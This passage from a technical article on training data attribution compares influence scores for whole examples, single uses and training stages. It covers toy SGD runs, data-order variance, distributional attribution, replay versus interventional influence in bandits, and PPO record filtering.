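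Lee and colleagues also concede that such a total may accurately reflect the cumulative effect. If an example's early help and later harm really do offset each other, a total near zero is correct for judging whether the final model would do better without that example. But the total is unsuitable for explaining what drove a particular stage, which is their aim.

Whether the parts cancel also depends on the kind of score. Take the same three-step run, but with a query whose target is ⅓:

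| Score | First use of $z$ | Last use of $z$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step credit | 0.042 | −0.039 | 0.003 |
| Removal effect, one use at a time | −0.029 | −0.039 | −0.068 |
| Removal effect, both uses together | – | – | 0.013 |

The first use of $z$ moves the parameter from 0 to 0.5, which is closer to the target of ⅓, and the last use moves it from 0.25 to 0.625, which is further away. The two credits nearly cancel. The removal effects don't cancel, because the run ends too high and leaving out either use would bring it closer to the target. Leaving out both would keep the parameter at 0, which is slightly worse than 0.625. So $z$ as a whole helps a little, but the sum of the single removals has the wrong sign because each use does harm given the other.

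A sign change in one kind of score is therefore weak evidence about another. Lee and colleagues found sign changes in checkpoint scores, so the argument applies most directly to TracIn, which adds up similar quantities. SOURCE adds up each stage's contribution to the final model, and those contributions can have the same sign even when the checkpoint scores do not.

Cancellation also makes a total less reliable. Suppose an example's early contribution is 10 and its late contribution is −9. An error of 20% in the early score moves the total from 1 to −1 or 3. Deng and colleagues found that scores for early uses are the least accurate. A total near zero is better evidence that an example doesn't matter when its early and late contributions are small too.

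### The same data in a different order

If the data were reshuffled, training would use the same example at a different step, with different parameters and other examples in the batch. A score for an example-time pair therefore applies to only one run. The two uses of $z$ and the one use of $y$ can come in three orders. The table gives the results for the original query, whose target is 1.

| Order | Final query loss | Effect of removing $y$ | Effect of removing both uses of $z$ |
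|---|---|---|---|
| $y$, $z$, $z$ | 0.031 | 0 | 0.469 |
| $z$, $y$, $z$ | 0.070 | −0.039 | 0.430 |
| $z$, $z$, $y$ | 0.195 | −0.164 | 0.305 |
| Average | 0.099 | −0.068 | 0.401 |

Depending on the order, $y$ does no harm at all or more than doubles the final loss of a model trained on $z$ alone.

Order also matters in real models, though usually much less than in this tiny run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss across five runs was 0.0072 when only the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs give only a rough estimate, so the differences between these figures mean little, but either source alone produced most of the spread. For an image generator, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that varying only the data order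 reproduced 51% of the usual spread in image quality scores, varying only the starting parameters reproduced 67%, and varying only the random noise added at each training step reproduced 77%.

Attribution scores vary between runs as well. In *MathaMAGICal*, rankings of the same text blocks from different runs were almost uncorrelated. *f-INE* (2025) trained with three random seeds and divided the standard deviation of each example's score by the absolute value of its mean. This ratio was on average 64% lower for its own method than for LESS, a gradient-based method for selecting data. A lower ratio shows that scores are more stable, but not that they are more accurate, since a method that gave each example the same arbitrary score in every run would have a ratio of zero.

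### Averaging over runs

One response is to average the effect over many runs. Bae and colleagues average over random choices of batches but keep the starting parameters fixed in the derivation. This is because a network's hidden units can swap roles without changing what it computes, so averaging the parameters of two equivalent networks may produce a useless one. To cover different starting parameters, they average the scores from separate runs.

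A score averaged over runs can still depend on when an example was used. A researcher can hold the example at one position and shuffle everything else, which gives the average effect of using it early or late. In the table of orders, each position of $y$ has its own row, and the last row averages over the positions. SOURCE falls between these two approaches, since it averages over positions within a stage but keeps the stages separate.

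Mlodozeniec and colleagues go beyond averages. They regard training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and they call the prediction of how this distribution changes *distributional training data attribution*. An example's influence is then some measure of the difference between the results of training with it and without it. They suggest three measures:

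- **Mean influence** is the change in the average result.
- **Variance influence** is the change in the spread of the results.
- **Wasserstein influence** is the distance between the two distributions, measured by how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other.

For $y$ in the table, the mean influence is −0.068. Removing $y$ also eliminates the spread in the final loss. The loss has a standard deviation of 0.070 over the three orders with $y$ and is always 0.031 without it. The Wasserstein distance, which reflects both changes, is 0.097.

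Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while another point had only a modest effect on the average but made predictions across runs much more uncertain.

### What influence functions estimate

Mlodozeniec and colleagues used this framework to explain why influence functions work at all for neural networks. They follow the parameters $\theta_t$ together with the displacement caused by giving one example less weight, which obeys the recursion behind the unrolled estimate. If SGD settles at a local minimum, they prove that the displacement settles too, at

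$$H^{+}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)+v.$$

$H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the Hessian along curved directions and ignores flat ones, and $v$ is a displacement in the flat directions. The first term is the influence function. So we can train a model on all the data, add the influence function divided by the number of examples to its parameters, and treat the result as a random draw from the models that training without $z$ would produce.

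The term $v$ depends on the history of the run, so it contains any lasting effect of timing on the displacement around a given minimum. In a test with a small network that predicts concrete strength, $v$ barely affected the predictions, and the correlation between the influence function and exact unrolled differentiation rose to about 90% late in training. This suggests that timing matters little for that network once it has converged, but the test is weaker evidence about a language model that stops training after one epoch.

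The proof assumes learning rates that shrink but whose sum grows without limit, so that the model has time to settle, whereas Wang and colleagues' error bound for single-use scores assumes that the sum stays bounded, so that the model never moves far. These conditions are incompatible, and pretraining a large language model may meet neither.

The convergence proof is compatible with Wang and colleagues' objection that the parameters and the Hessian change during training. Once a long run has settled near one minimum, both hardly change, and later steps have erased most of the effects of earlier ones, except in the flat directions.

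### Testing the distributional view

Like Bae and colleagues, Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the poor match between the predicted and actual effects of removing a single example to noise. They trained the concrete-strength network with 500 random seeds and retrained it without each of four examples. For individual models, predictions from exact unrolled differentiation had almost no correlation with the retrained results. When both were averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%. This supports their explanation, but the correlation is based on only four examples and one query.

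They also tested whether influence functions better describe single training runs or the average over runs. They trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, then retrained them without 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. In one version, they removed the images that each model's own scores ranked as most harmful. In the other, they removed the same images for all ten models, chosen by average score. Retraining improved test accuracy in both cases, but the common list gave the larger average gain. They argue that if influence functions were accurate for single runs, a separate list for each run should do at least as well as a common one.

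Averaging ten sets of scores could also explain this result, because it reduces the error in the scores. A common list could therefore win even if the harmful images differed between runs. Removing 5,000 images also changes the batches throughout training, so the retrained model doesn't follow the original run even with the same seed. The experiment therefore doesn't test scores defined by keeping every other example in its original position.

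Influence functions did worse at predicting the variance across training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random tenths of the data, trained 50 models on each remaining set, and ranked the removals by their effects on the mean and the variance. For an MNIST network, the removals that most changed the mean overlapped by 11% with those that most changed the variance, about what chance would give. Only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in the variance well. This may be because it follows the actual steps of each run, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

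### One run or the average run

If the deployed model was trained in the order $z$, $z$, $y$, someone investigating it should conclude that $y$ raised its query loss by 0.164. The average harm of 0.068 is more useful for deciding whether to include $y$ in a new run with an unknown order, though it does not match the harm in any of the three models. If the developer can choose the order, the values for each position are more useful than their average.

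Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that scores for a single run are fragile, because training can be chaotic and a small change in the data may lead to a different solution even when all the random choices stay the same. They add that removing one example can shift the positions of all later ones. Hara and colleagues' comparison avoids that shift by leaving the example's place in the batch empty, but training can still be chaotic.

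Repeating a training run exactly may also be impossible. *The FID Lottery* trained the image generator 24 times with the same starting parameters, data order and noise. Graphics processors can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences grew until the models' parameters typically differed by 5 to 6% of their norm. Deng and colleagues found this error small, but their runs were short. In a long run, the change measured by retraining without one use of an example may be mainly rounding noise unless the hardware repeats its calculations exactly. A program can still calculate the first-order score from the recorded steps, but a single retraining run can't confirm it.

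### One pass over the data and repeated texts

When training makes a single pass over the data, each example is used only once, so it has one score and there is nothing to add. The problem returns if the dataset contains two copies of a text, because each copy counts as a separate example. If the two uses of $z$ in the three-step run are copies of one document, their individual removal effects are 0.055 and 0.211, but removing both copies again increases the loss by 0.430.

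Averaging over orders gives both copies the same score, since each is equally likely to take either position. Each copy's average removal effect is 0.104, so the two sum to 0.208, but removing both raises the loss by 0.401 on average. Averaging therefore doesn't correct for the copies' overlap. To measure the effect of the text, a researcher has to remove all its copies together, and must first decide whether paraphrases and partial quotations count as copies.

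## When later training data depend on earlier updates

Removing a document from a fixed dataset doesn't change the other documents, but some models help produce their own training data. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives rewards and trains on the record of what it did. In the simplest case, a *bandit*, the learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees a reward only for the arm it chose. The post-training of language models, which follows pretraining, often works similarly. The model writes answers to prompts, a second model grades them, and the updates make highly graded answers more likely.

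A *round* is one cycle of collecting data and updating the model, and the model's *policy* is the probability it gives to each possible action. Leaving out one update changes the later parameters, and it also changes the later data because the altered model acts differently. Unlike replay, recollection includes this change in the data.

### Replay influence and interventional influence

Rege gives both ideas a formal definition. Suppose that round $t$ consists of one interaction $z_t$ (an action and its outcome) and one update, and that the update at round $t$ has weight $1+\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon=-1$ skips the update but leaves the interaction in the history. Let $F$ be the score of the final model, such as its expected reward, and let $\theta^\epsilon(z_{1:T})$ be the final parameters after training on the interactions $z_1,\dots,z_T$ with that weight. The replay influence is

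$$I^{\text{rep}}_t(z_{1:T})=\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,F\big(\theta^\epsilon(z_{1:T})\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}.$$

The interventional influence keeps the interactions only up to round $t$:

$$I^{\text{int}}_t(z_{1:t})=\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\sum_c Q^\epsilon(c)\,F\big(\theta^\epsilon(z_{1:t},c)\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}.$$

The sum runs over every possible continuation $c$ of the history, and $Q^\epsilon(c)$ is the probability that the model with the changed weight would collect $c$. A positive value of either influence means the update helped.

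The definition has to fix the history through round $t$ and nothing later. If it also fixed the later interactions, they couldn't respond to the change, and the result would be replay again. If it left out round $t$, it would average over everything that could have happened in that round and no longer describe this particular use of $z_t$. Changing the weight at round $t$ can't affect the probability of the fixed history, because the model updates only after it has seen $z_t$.

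### A bandit with two rounds

Rege's example has two arms, A and B, and the policy is the probability $p$ of choosing A. After a reward $R$, the update is

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=\text{logit}(p)+\begin{cases}\eta R/p & \text{after choosing A}\\ -\eta R/(1-p) & \text{after choosing B,}\end{cases}$$

where $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm makes up for the fact that the learner rarely tries an unlikely arm.

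The learner starts at $p=\tfrac14$ with a learning rate of $\tfrac14\ln 3\approx0.275$. In the first round it chooses A and receives a reward of 1. The update adds $\ln 3$ to a logit of $-\ln 3$, so $p$ rises to ½. In the second round, the learning rate is 1.5, A always gives a reward of 1, and B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. A is the better arm, so the score is the final probability of choosing A. The table compares this run with one that skips the first update and starts the second round at $p=\tfrac14$.

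| Second round | Probability with the first update | Final score | Probability without it | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.25 | 0.993 |
| B, reward | 0.45 | 0.047 | 0.675 | 0.043 |
| B, no reward | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0.250 |

With the first update, the average final score is 0.523. Replay uses the final scores without the update but keeps the second round's original probabilities, which gives an average of 0.528. By this measure the update was slightly harmful, with an effect of −0.006. Recollection also uses the second round's probabilities without the update, which gives an average of 0.296. By this measure the update helped, with an effect of 0.227.

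The signs differ because skipping the update has two opposite effects, and replay includes only the first. If the learner chooses A in the second round, starting from ¼ doubles the push towards A (from 3 to 6 on the logit scale), so the learner ends slightly more likely to choose A. But from ¼ the learner chooses A half as often, and choosing B usually moves it almost all the way to B.

Rege proves that such reversals occur for any second learning rate above 1, provided that B gives a reward almost as often as A. His informal explanation is that the learner picks the worse arm, receives no reward and corrects itself. But under his update rule, a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged, so the learner can't correct itself this way. The proof uses the rewarded choice of A described here.

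This example depends on the large learning rate. With a second learning rate of 0.1 and everything else the same, the effect is 0.222 under replay and 0.248 under recollection. Rege also proves that, for this type of bandit, the gap between the two influences is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate if the policy stays away from 0 and 1 and the learning rates are small enough (always below 1). For a fixed learning rate, the bound also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so it is weak for long runs.

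### Why replay cannot supply the missing part

Applying the product rule to the definition of interventional influence splits it into two terms:

$$I^{\text{int}}_t=\mathbb{E}\big[I^{\text{rep}}_t\big]+\sum_c\dot Q(c)\,F\big(\theta(z_{1:t},c)\big).$$

The first term is the replay influence, averaged over the continuations that the original model might have collected. In the second term, $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of continuation $c$ changes with $\epsilon$. In the bandit with a second learning rate of 1.5, the two terms are −0.010 and 0.236, and sum to 0.226. When the data don't depend on the model, as in ordinary training on a fixed dataset, $\dot Q$ is zero and only the replay term remains.

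Rege shows that replay experiments cannot in general determine the second term, however many are run. The counterexample is a two-round process in which the first interaction is always the same and leaves the model at $\theta=\epsilon$, so that $\theta=0$ in the ordinary run. The second interaction is 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ describes how the environment reacts to the model. The final score is the second interaction.

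In the ordinary run, the second interaction is 1 with probability ½, whatever $\gamma$ is. On any fixed record, changing $\epsilon$ does not affect the score, because the score is the number in the record. Replay experiments therefore give the same results for every $\gamma$, even if the researcher can try all the records and knows how likely each one was. The interventional influence, however, is $\gamma/4$. Skipping the first update lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.018 when $\gamma=4$ and raises it to 0.982 when $\gamma=-4$. Replay experiments miss this effect because they hold the data fixed, while here the first update affects the score by changing the later data.

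### When logged data are enough

The missing information is available if the model influences its data only through its own actions, and the researcher knows the probability of each action. Rege divides an interaction into a context (such as a prompt), an action (an answer) and a reward. He requires that the context and the reward depend only on what has already happened in the log and, for the reward, on the current action. They may not depend directly on the model's parameters. When we compare the probability of a continuation under the changed and the original model, the unknown probabilities of contexts and rewards then cancel:

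$$\frac{Q^\epsilon(c)}{Q^0(c)}=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi^\epsilon_s(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi^0_s(a_s\mid x_s)}.$$

Here $\pi^\epsilon_s(a_s\mid x_s)$ is the probability that the changed model assigns to action $a_s$ in context $x_s$ at round $s$, and $\pi^0_s(a_s\mid x_s)$ is the original model's probability. The researcher can therefore reweight data from the original process instead of collecting new data. In the bandit, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for choosing A and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for choosing B. Multiplying the original probabilities in the table by these ratios gives the new ones, and the average score is again 0.296.

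The method also requires a known update rule, a final score that the researcher can compute from the original process, and an original model that could have taken every action the changed model might take. A program that chooses the next prompts by testing the current model could violate the condition on contexts, because the prompts would depend on the model in a way the log doesn't record. Rege proves that identification fails if such an unknown dependence is possible.

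Even when all the conditions hold, the formula requires an average over many continuations of the same history, and a single training run supplies only one. The ratios multiply across rounds, so a few continuations can dominate the average. If every round had ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 with equal probability, the mean squared weight would grow by a factor of 1.25 per round and reach several billion after 100 rounds. Logged data can therefore determine the influence in principle but give an estimate too noisy to be useful.

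### A window of later rounds

One compromise is to let the data respond to the change for only the next $L$ rounds. After that, the original model collects the data, while the changed model continues to train on them until the end of the run. With $L=0$ this is the average replay influence, and when $L$ covers all the remaining rounds it is the full interventional influence. Each round contributes its own part of the gap between the two, so the error of a window is the sum of the contributions it omits. Rege bounds this error by

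$$b\,\sum_{s>t+L}k_s\,v_s\,\big(\rho_{t+1}\,\rho_{t+2}\cdots\rho_{s-1}\big).$$

The sum runs over the rounds outside the window, and every factor is an upper bound. $b$ bounds how far the change in weight moves the parameters at round $t$, and $\rho_u$ bounds the factor by which the update at round $u$ can enlarge a displacement. $k_s$ bounds how strongly a displacement can affect the data at round $s$, and $v_s$ bounds how much the expected final score can vary with what happens in that round.

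If every update shrinks a displacement by at least a tenth, so that $\rho_u=0.9$, the bound falls by a tenth for each round added to the window. In a very long run, a window of about 29 rounds then reduces the bound to 5% of its value for replay. But neural networks usually have flat directions, so in practice $\rho_u$ is at least 1 and the bound shrinks only because fewer rounds remain outside the window. The bound is a worst-case limit, so a short window may still be accurate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

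Rege's results are mathematical, and he reports no experiments. He proposes that methods confined to recent data approximate these windowed targets, but this is his interpretation, and the developers of those methods derived them in other ways.

### Attributing single experiences

The first experiments on attribution in this kind of training avoided the feedback loop by staying inside one round. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, PPO runs the current policy, stores thousands of records of states, actions and rewards, and makes many updates on them before collecting new data. The data are fixed within a round, so Hu and colleagues could score each record with TracIn. Because this setting has no validation set, they used as their query the average log-probability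 of the recorded actions, weighted by each action's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the most harmful records often had advantage estimates with the wrong sign or a large error, judged against the results of playing on many times from the same state and action. A wrong sign makes a good move count as bad, or the reverse. In a test on single rounds, removing the records with negative scores and repeating the round's updates from the same starting parameters consistently improved the policy.

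They then filtered the data in every round and used the improved policy to collect the next round's data. On a range of games and simulated control tasks, this method needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Dropping records at random did worse than ordinary training. They tried several discard rates and reported the best, which favours their method somewhat. They acknowledge that the scores lack "a clear counterfactual interpretation". The gains show that filtering by these scores works, but they don't measure how much any one record changed the final policy.

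*RL-IF* (2026) extends attribution over several rounds and also estimates the effect of the changed data. It removes one use of a record and follows the resulting displacement through later updates, using the same factors $I-\eta H$ as the unrolled estimate. At each update in a later round, it adds a sampling term that gives more weight to records the displaced policy would have been more likely to produce. Without this term, the estimate is a replay score.

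The retraining test, in which the updated policy collects new data, covered two consecutive rounds on two simulated walking robots. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| *RL-IF* without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| *RL-IF* with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The sampling term made almost no difference, and *RL-IF* concludes that the simpler estimate is often sufficient. With only two rounds, though, the changed policy collects new data only once, so its effect on the data cannot compound. The scores are also all low, so a small improvement from the sampling term would be hard to detect.

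The sampling term may have helped in FrozenLake, where the experimenters removed single records. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.687 with the term and 0.461 without it, but the standard errors were 0.041 and 0.161, and TracIn reached 0.538. *RL-IF* attributes the difference between the environments partly to FrozenLake's learning rate, which was 50 times higher, and this is consistent with Rege's bound for small steps. But the FrozenLake policy was trained with SGD and the robot policies with Adam, so the learning rates aren't directly comparable. The FrozenLake policy also had more freedom to change, because its listed settings had no penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data, while the robots' settings did.

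Measuring a record's effect over more rounds of training can reverse its score. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some records that steadied the lander appeared harmful within their own round but were beneficial over several rounds. *RL-IF* uses these longer-term scores to select data. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records, drops some of the most harmful ones, then returns to the start of the window and trains again on the rest. Across six environments, it needed 42.8% fewer rounds of new data on average to reach the same performance as ordinary training. A replay score suits this procedure because the second pass also replays stored data.

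### Post-training language models

Both papers also report training GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. A classifier graded each continuation the model wrote, and PPO used the grades to update the model. Hu and colleagues treated each prompt and its continuation as one record. They dropped about half the records in each round, matched the toxicity level of ordinary training in less than half as many rounds, and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

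*RL-IF*, with a window of two rounds, was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the method of Hu and colleagues. Both methods used a discard ratio of 10%, so Hu and colleagues' method dropped far fewer records than in their own experiment, where part of its advantage came from training on half as much data. For the language model, *RL-IF* used the estimate without the sampling term.

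Neither paper checked the language-model scores by removing records and letting the model write new answers. According to Rege, other work on post-training also uses substitutes for collecting all the data again, such as estimating influence from stored answers. For language models, it therefore remains untested how much of a single answer's influence comes from changing the answers the model writes later.

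## Arguments for the example, the single use and the stage as the unit

When a model produces its own training data, each record comes from one action at one moment, so the single use is the natural unit to score. Rege argues that the same content counts as causally distinct objects when a learner encounters it at different times and in different states. The choice is less obvious with a fixed dataset, because training can use a document many times and a developer can remove all of those uses at once by deleting the document.

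### The argument for example-time pairs

The case for scoring each use separately has three premises:

1. The final model depends on the order in which training used the data.
2. A question about one trained model is a question about the run that produced it, so it concerns particular uses.
3. The effect of a use changes during training in ways that differ between examples, so one score per example and a common correction for time can't replace separate scores.

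Order affects networks that stop training before they converge, but this supports pair scores less than it seems to, because reshuffling the data moves every example at once. Two shuffles can give different models even if moving one document would barely change that document's effect. In the small concrete-strength network that Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied, the part of an example's effect that depended on the run's history barely mattered after convergence.

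The premise about particular uses is the weakest of the three. Ilyas and Engstrom make the case for run-specific questions by splitting the error of a prediction into two parts. Let $f(w)$ be the output of a model trained with data weights $w$, and $\hat f(w)$ the attribution method's prediction. Averaged over random starting parameters and data orders,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big].$$

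A better method can reduce the first term. The second is the spread between runs on the same data, which no score for the data can predict. If the researcher fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, the spread disappears and exact prediction becomes possible in principle. But $w$ still contains only one weight per example, which multiplies the example's loss every time training uses it. So a researcher can ask how a document affected one specific model without asking about any single use of it.

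In a single epoch, each example is used once, so scoring the example and scoring its use are the same. The only remaining disagreement is whether the score should depend on the example's position in training. Wang and colleagues object that influence functions ignore position. This is an objection to the formula, since a whole-example score that follows the actual training run accounts for position.

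The evidence for the third premise is mixed. In the toy network of Lee and colleagues, the effect of time depended on the query as well as on the example. But in Xu and Wu's experiments, most examples kept roughly the same relative position throughout training. All the rankings of single examples come from small models.

These premises justify using pair scores to find out when an example affected a particular model, if its effect changed during the run. They don't show that anyone needs pair scores to find out whether the model would have been different without the example.

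### The argument for whole examples

Developers usually shuffle their data, so the random seed determines whether the model trains on a document at step 500 or step 50,000. Many decisions about data also apply to every use of a document. A developer who deletes a document, filters it out or loses the licence for it removes it from all epochs.

Scoring whole examples also produces fewer numbers. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses the term "metagradient" for the set of slopes that MAGIC computes, one per example. A single metagradient yields predictions for the removal of any subset of the data. With 50,000 images and ten epochs, each query needs 50,000 scores, compared with 500,000 for pairs of example and step. The backward pass of Ilyas and Engstrom already calculates each example's contribution at every step before adding them up, so the extra scores take little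 extra computation, but they are difficult to check.

Retraining without a single use of an example gives a weak signal. Even the best method that Deng and colleagues tested agreed well with this retraining in some settings and hardly at all in others. Changing the weights of many uses at once, as in the 100-step windows of *MathaMAGICal*, gives a stronger signal, but a good result for groups does not show that the scores for individual uses are accurate.

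This objection applies less to estimating scores than to testing them. If a method adds up the scores of an example's uses to get its total, the total includes their errors and is more accurate only if those errors cancel.

### An experiment with a planted cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how attribution can appear to work at a fine scale when it doesn't. The experiment used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model received a bonus for including the nonsense word "QZXBT" in some of its answers, but only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. An accurate attribution method should pick out the rewarded answers.

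Several gradient-based methods picked out the rewarded answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But a control that ranked steps only by gradient size, without using information about the behaviour, matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. When Nautiyal compared only answers from the early steps that had changed the model, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. The methods used one gradient for each step, so all the answers in a step shared a score. They identified the steps that trained the model but did not separate the rewarded answers from the others.

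Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer, using answers newly generated from a saved checkpoint because the training logs didn't contain the original text. Each method was scored on how often it ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it, after a correction for each answer's fluency as measured by the model. Across five sets of answers from three trained models, the scores ranged from 0.446 to 0.629, where chance is 0.5. Two sets from the same model gave 0.624 and 0.526, so a researcher with only one set could have concluded either that the method worked or that it was close to chance.

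The rewarded answers mattered as a group. In an earlier, closely matched setup, retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 0.15 to 0.35, while removing a random group of the same size had no effect. There were only 20 test prompts, so the smallest drop was three prompts, but the group's effect is still better supported than any single answer's score.

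Small units aren't always noisier. When Nautiyal compared the gradient of the planted word alone with a target taken from the model's actual answers, the two pointed in a similar direction in all three runs. The signal was in a few tokens, and the rest of a long answer hid it. Splitting the text more finely can therefore help even where splitting training into shorter periods doesn't.

### Is timing an accident?

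The point about shuffling doesn't apply to schedules that developers design. They choose to fine-tune after pretraining, and they may add more code or mathematics near the end of pretraining. Because they choose when to use this data, averaging over all possible positions would describe a run nobody intends to carry out. Developers also choose when to run a data-selection program, even if the candidate texts arrive in random order.

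Some effects of timing also persist when the order changes. Nishida and colleagues found a shift from literary to science texts that was broadly similar across their runs, including those of three 160-million-parameter models that differed only in data order. So although a single document's position in a shuffled run is random, the stage at which a kind of document has most effect may be fairly stable across runs, at least when the effect is measured as progress towards the final parameters.

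### Stages as a compromise

Scoring a kind of text at each of a few stages preserves the stable part of how its influence varies over training, without storing a score for every use. Stages also correspond to things developers can change, such as the dataset for a fine-tuning round.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, score a stage as a whole, without dividing the credit among its examples. They compare the actual model with one that skipped the stage. At each skipped step, the parameters and the optimizer's running average of gradients stay unchanged, and all other steps proceed as usual. Like the unrolled estimate, theirs follows each step's update through later training, but it also accounts for momentum and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. It covers SGD with momentum but not AdamW. The stage's score is the sum of its steps' scores.

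This counterfactual removes the stage's learning-rate schedule and weight decay along with its data, so a stage can be harmful without containing harmful documents. In experiments on images and text, the method identified stages that had introduced spurious correlations, which are misleading patterns that a model learns to rely on. An investigator would then need scores for individual examples within a stage to find the documents responsible.

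Adding up the scores of single steps can also give a badly wrong estimate for a stage. Suppose the first two steps of the three-step run form a stage, which contains the first use of $z$ and the use of $y$. The two steps have first-order scores of 0.047 and −0.047, which sum to zero, but skipping the stage would raise the query loss from 0.070 to 0.125, because the harm done by $y$ depended on the first use of $z$. For a real model, the approximation seems riskiest for the earliest stages. If a developer skipped pretraining and then fine-tuned, the model would start from random parameters, far from those at which the method measured the curvature.

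Another drawback of stages is that researchers must choose their boundaries. Zhang and colleagues allow any set of steps to count as a stage, so their definition doesn't help researchers divide up an ordinary pretraining run. Nishida and colleagues used the intervals between public checkpoints, which reflect when the developers saved the model. Lee and colleagues would place boundaries where the model's behaviour changes, but their toy network learned to separate animals from plants at one time and mammals from birds at another. A boundary that suits one query can therefore fall in the middle of a transition that matters for another. Because moving a boundary can change a stage's score, as the calculations with SOURCE showed, researchers should check that their conclusions hold under other reasonable boundaries.

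### Four tasks

The right unit depends on what someone intends to do with the score.

| Task | Counterfactual | Matching unit |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one model's answer | the same run, with the same later batches, without some of the data | the example, or the pair if the question is when it acted |
| Honour a deletion request | a run that never used the text | the example in all its uses and copies |
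| Decide when to apply data selection | the same run with selection switched on in different periods | the stage |
| Choose data for a new run | new runs with and without the proposed change | the example or group of texts, combined with a stage if the developer controls the order |

An investigator who wants to know whether a model would still have given an answer without a certain document needs the effect of removing that document from the training run. The effect of each use of the document matters when the total is close to zero and might hide large contributions that cancel, or when the investigator wants to know how the behaviour arose. If a model shows racial bias, for example, Zhang and colleagues would ask whether the bias came from the pretraining or fine-tuning stage.

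Someone who asks for a text to be deleted has no reason to care which training steps used it, so their request corresponds to Wang and colleagues' test of removing an example from all epochs. The time of use still matters for carrying out the request. If the remaining batches keep their order, a run without the text is identical to the original until the text's first use, so the developer can resume from the last checkpoint before that step instead of starting again.

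Some developers would rather edit the finished model to suppress what it learned from the text, which is called unlearning. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, call this an imperfect proxy. They cite evidence that suppressed behaviour can return when a model learns independent facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. An unlearned model may therefore differ from one that never used the text, and a low attribution score for the text after unlearning would not rule this out.

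The data selection program has to rank candidate texts at the current checkpoint, so it does use time-indexed scores. But the developer chooses the stages in which to run it, and Wang and colleagues tested this choice directly by switching selection on and off. An average score for each stage would be a poor substitute for that test, because if every candidate text in a stage had the same large effect, the average would be high but selection would gain nothing. Rege defines such an average for adaptive learning, as the influence of a round averaged over everything that might have happened in it.

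When choosing data for a new run, effects averaged over many runs are useful to a developer who will shuffle the data, while stage effects are useful to one who plans a curriculum, provided that they persist in other runs. Matlin and colleagues also distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing one mixture of data with another. Estimating the effect of one of these changes doesn't establish the effects of the others.

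### Past contribution and future value

Even an accurate score for an old run may be a bad guide to what the model should train on next. A document that taught the model something may be redundant once the model has learned it, while a document that contributed little may become useful after the model acquires the necessary background. Matlin and colleagues therefore reject the rule that the most influential examples of the past should receive the most weight in future. They define the value of a data change $a$ as

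$$\Delta_f(a\mid\theta_t,w,B_t),$$

the change in a metric $f$ that results from making the change at checkpoint $\theta_t$, with data mixture $w$ and remaining training budget $B_t$.

The three-step run can illustrate all three conditions. Suppose a developer adds one extra use of $z$ and the metric is the reduction in the final query loss.

| Parameter at the time of the extra use | Training that follows | Value of the extra use |
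|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | $y$, then $z$ | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | $z$, then $z$ | 0.006 |

The value of a use of $z$ is lower when the model is already closer to the target, when more training follows, and when the later data contain more of $z$. The past contribution of $z$ does not reflect these effects. Removing both of its uses from the original run would raise the final loss by 0.430, but one more use at the end would lower it by only 0.053.

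In large models, the amount of training can change which data are better. Matlin and colleagues cite runs with up to 7 to 9 billion parameters in which a model trained for several epochs on a limited amount of web text. Unfiltered text eventually gave better results than filtered text because the model had exhausted the smaller filtered pool through repetition.

Future value therefore depends on when the next decision is made, not on when an example was used. The checkpoint scores of Lee and colleagues are closer to future value than removal effects are, because the scores cover examples that the model hasn't seen. However, they don't account for the remaining budget, and the table shows how much this can matter.

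### Matching attribution to the intervention

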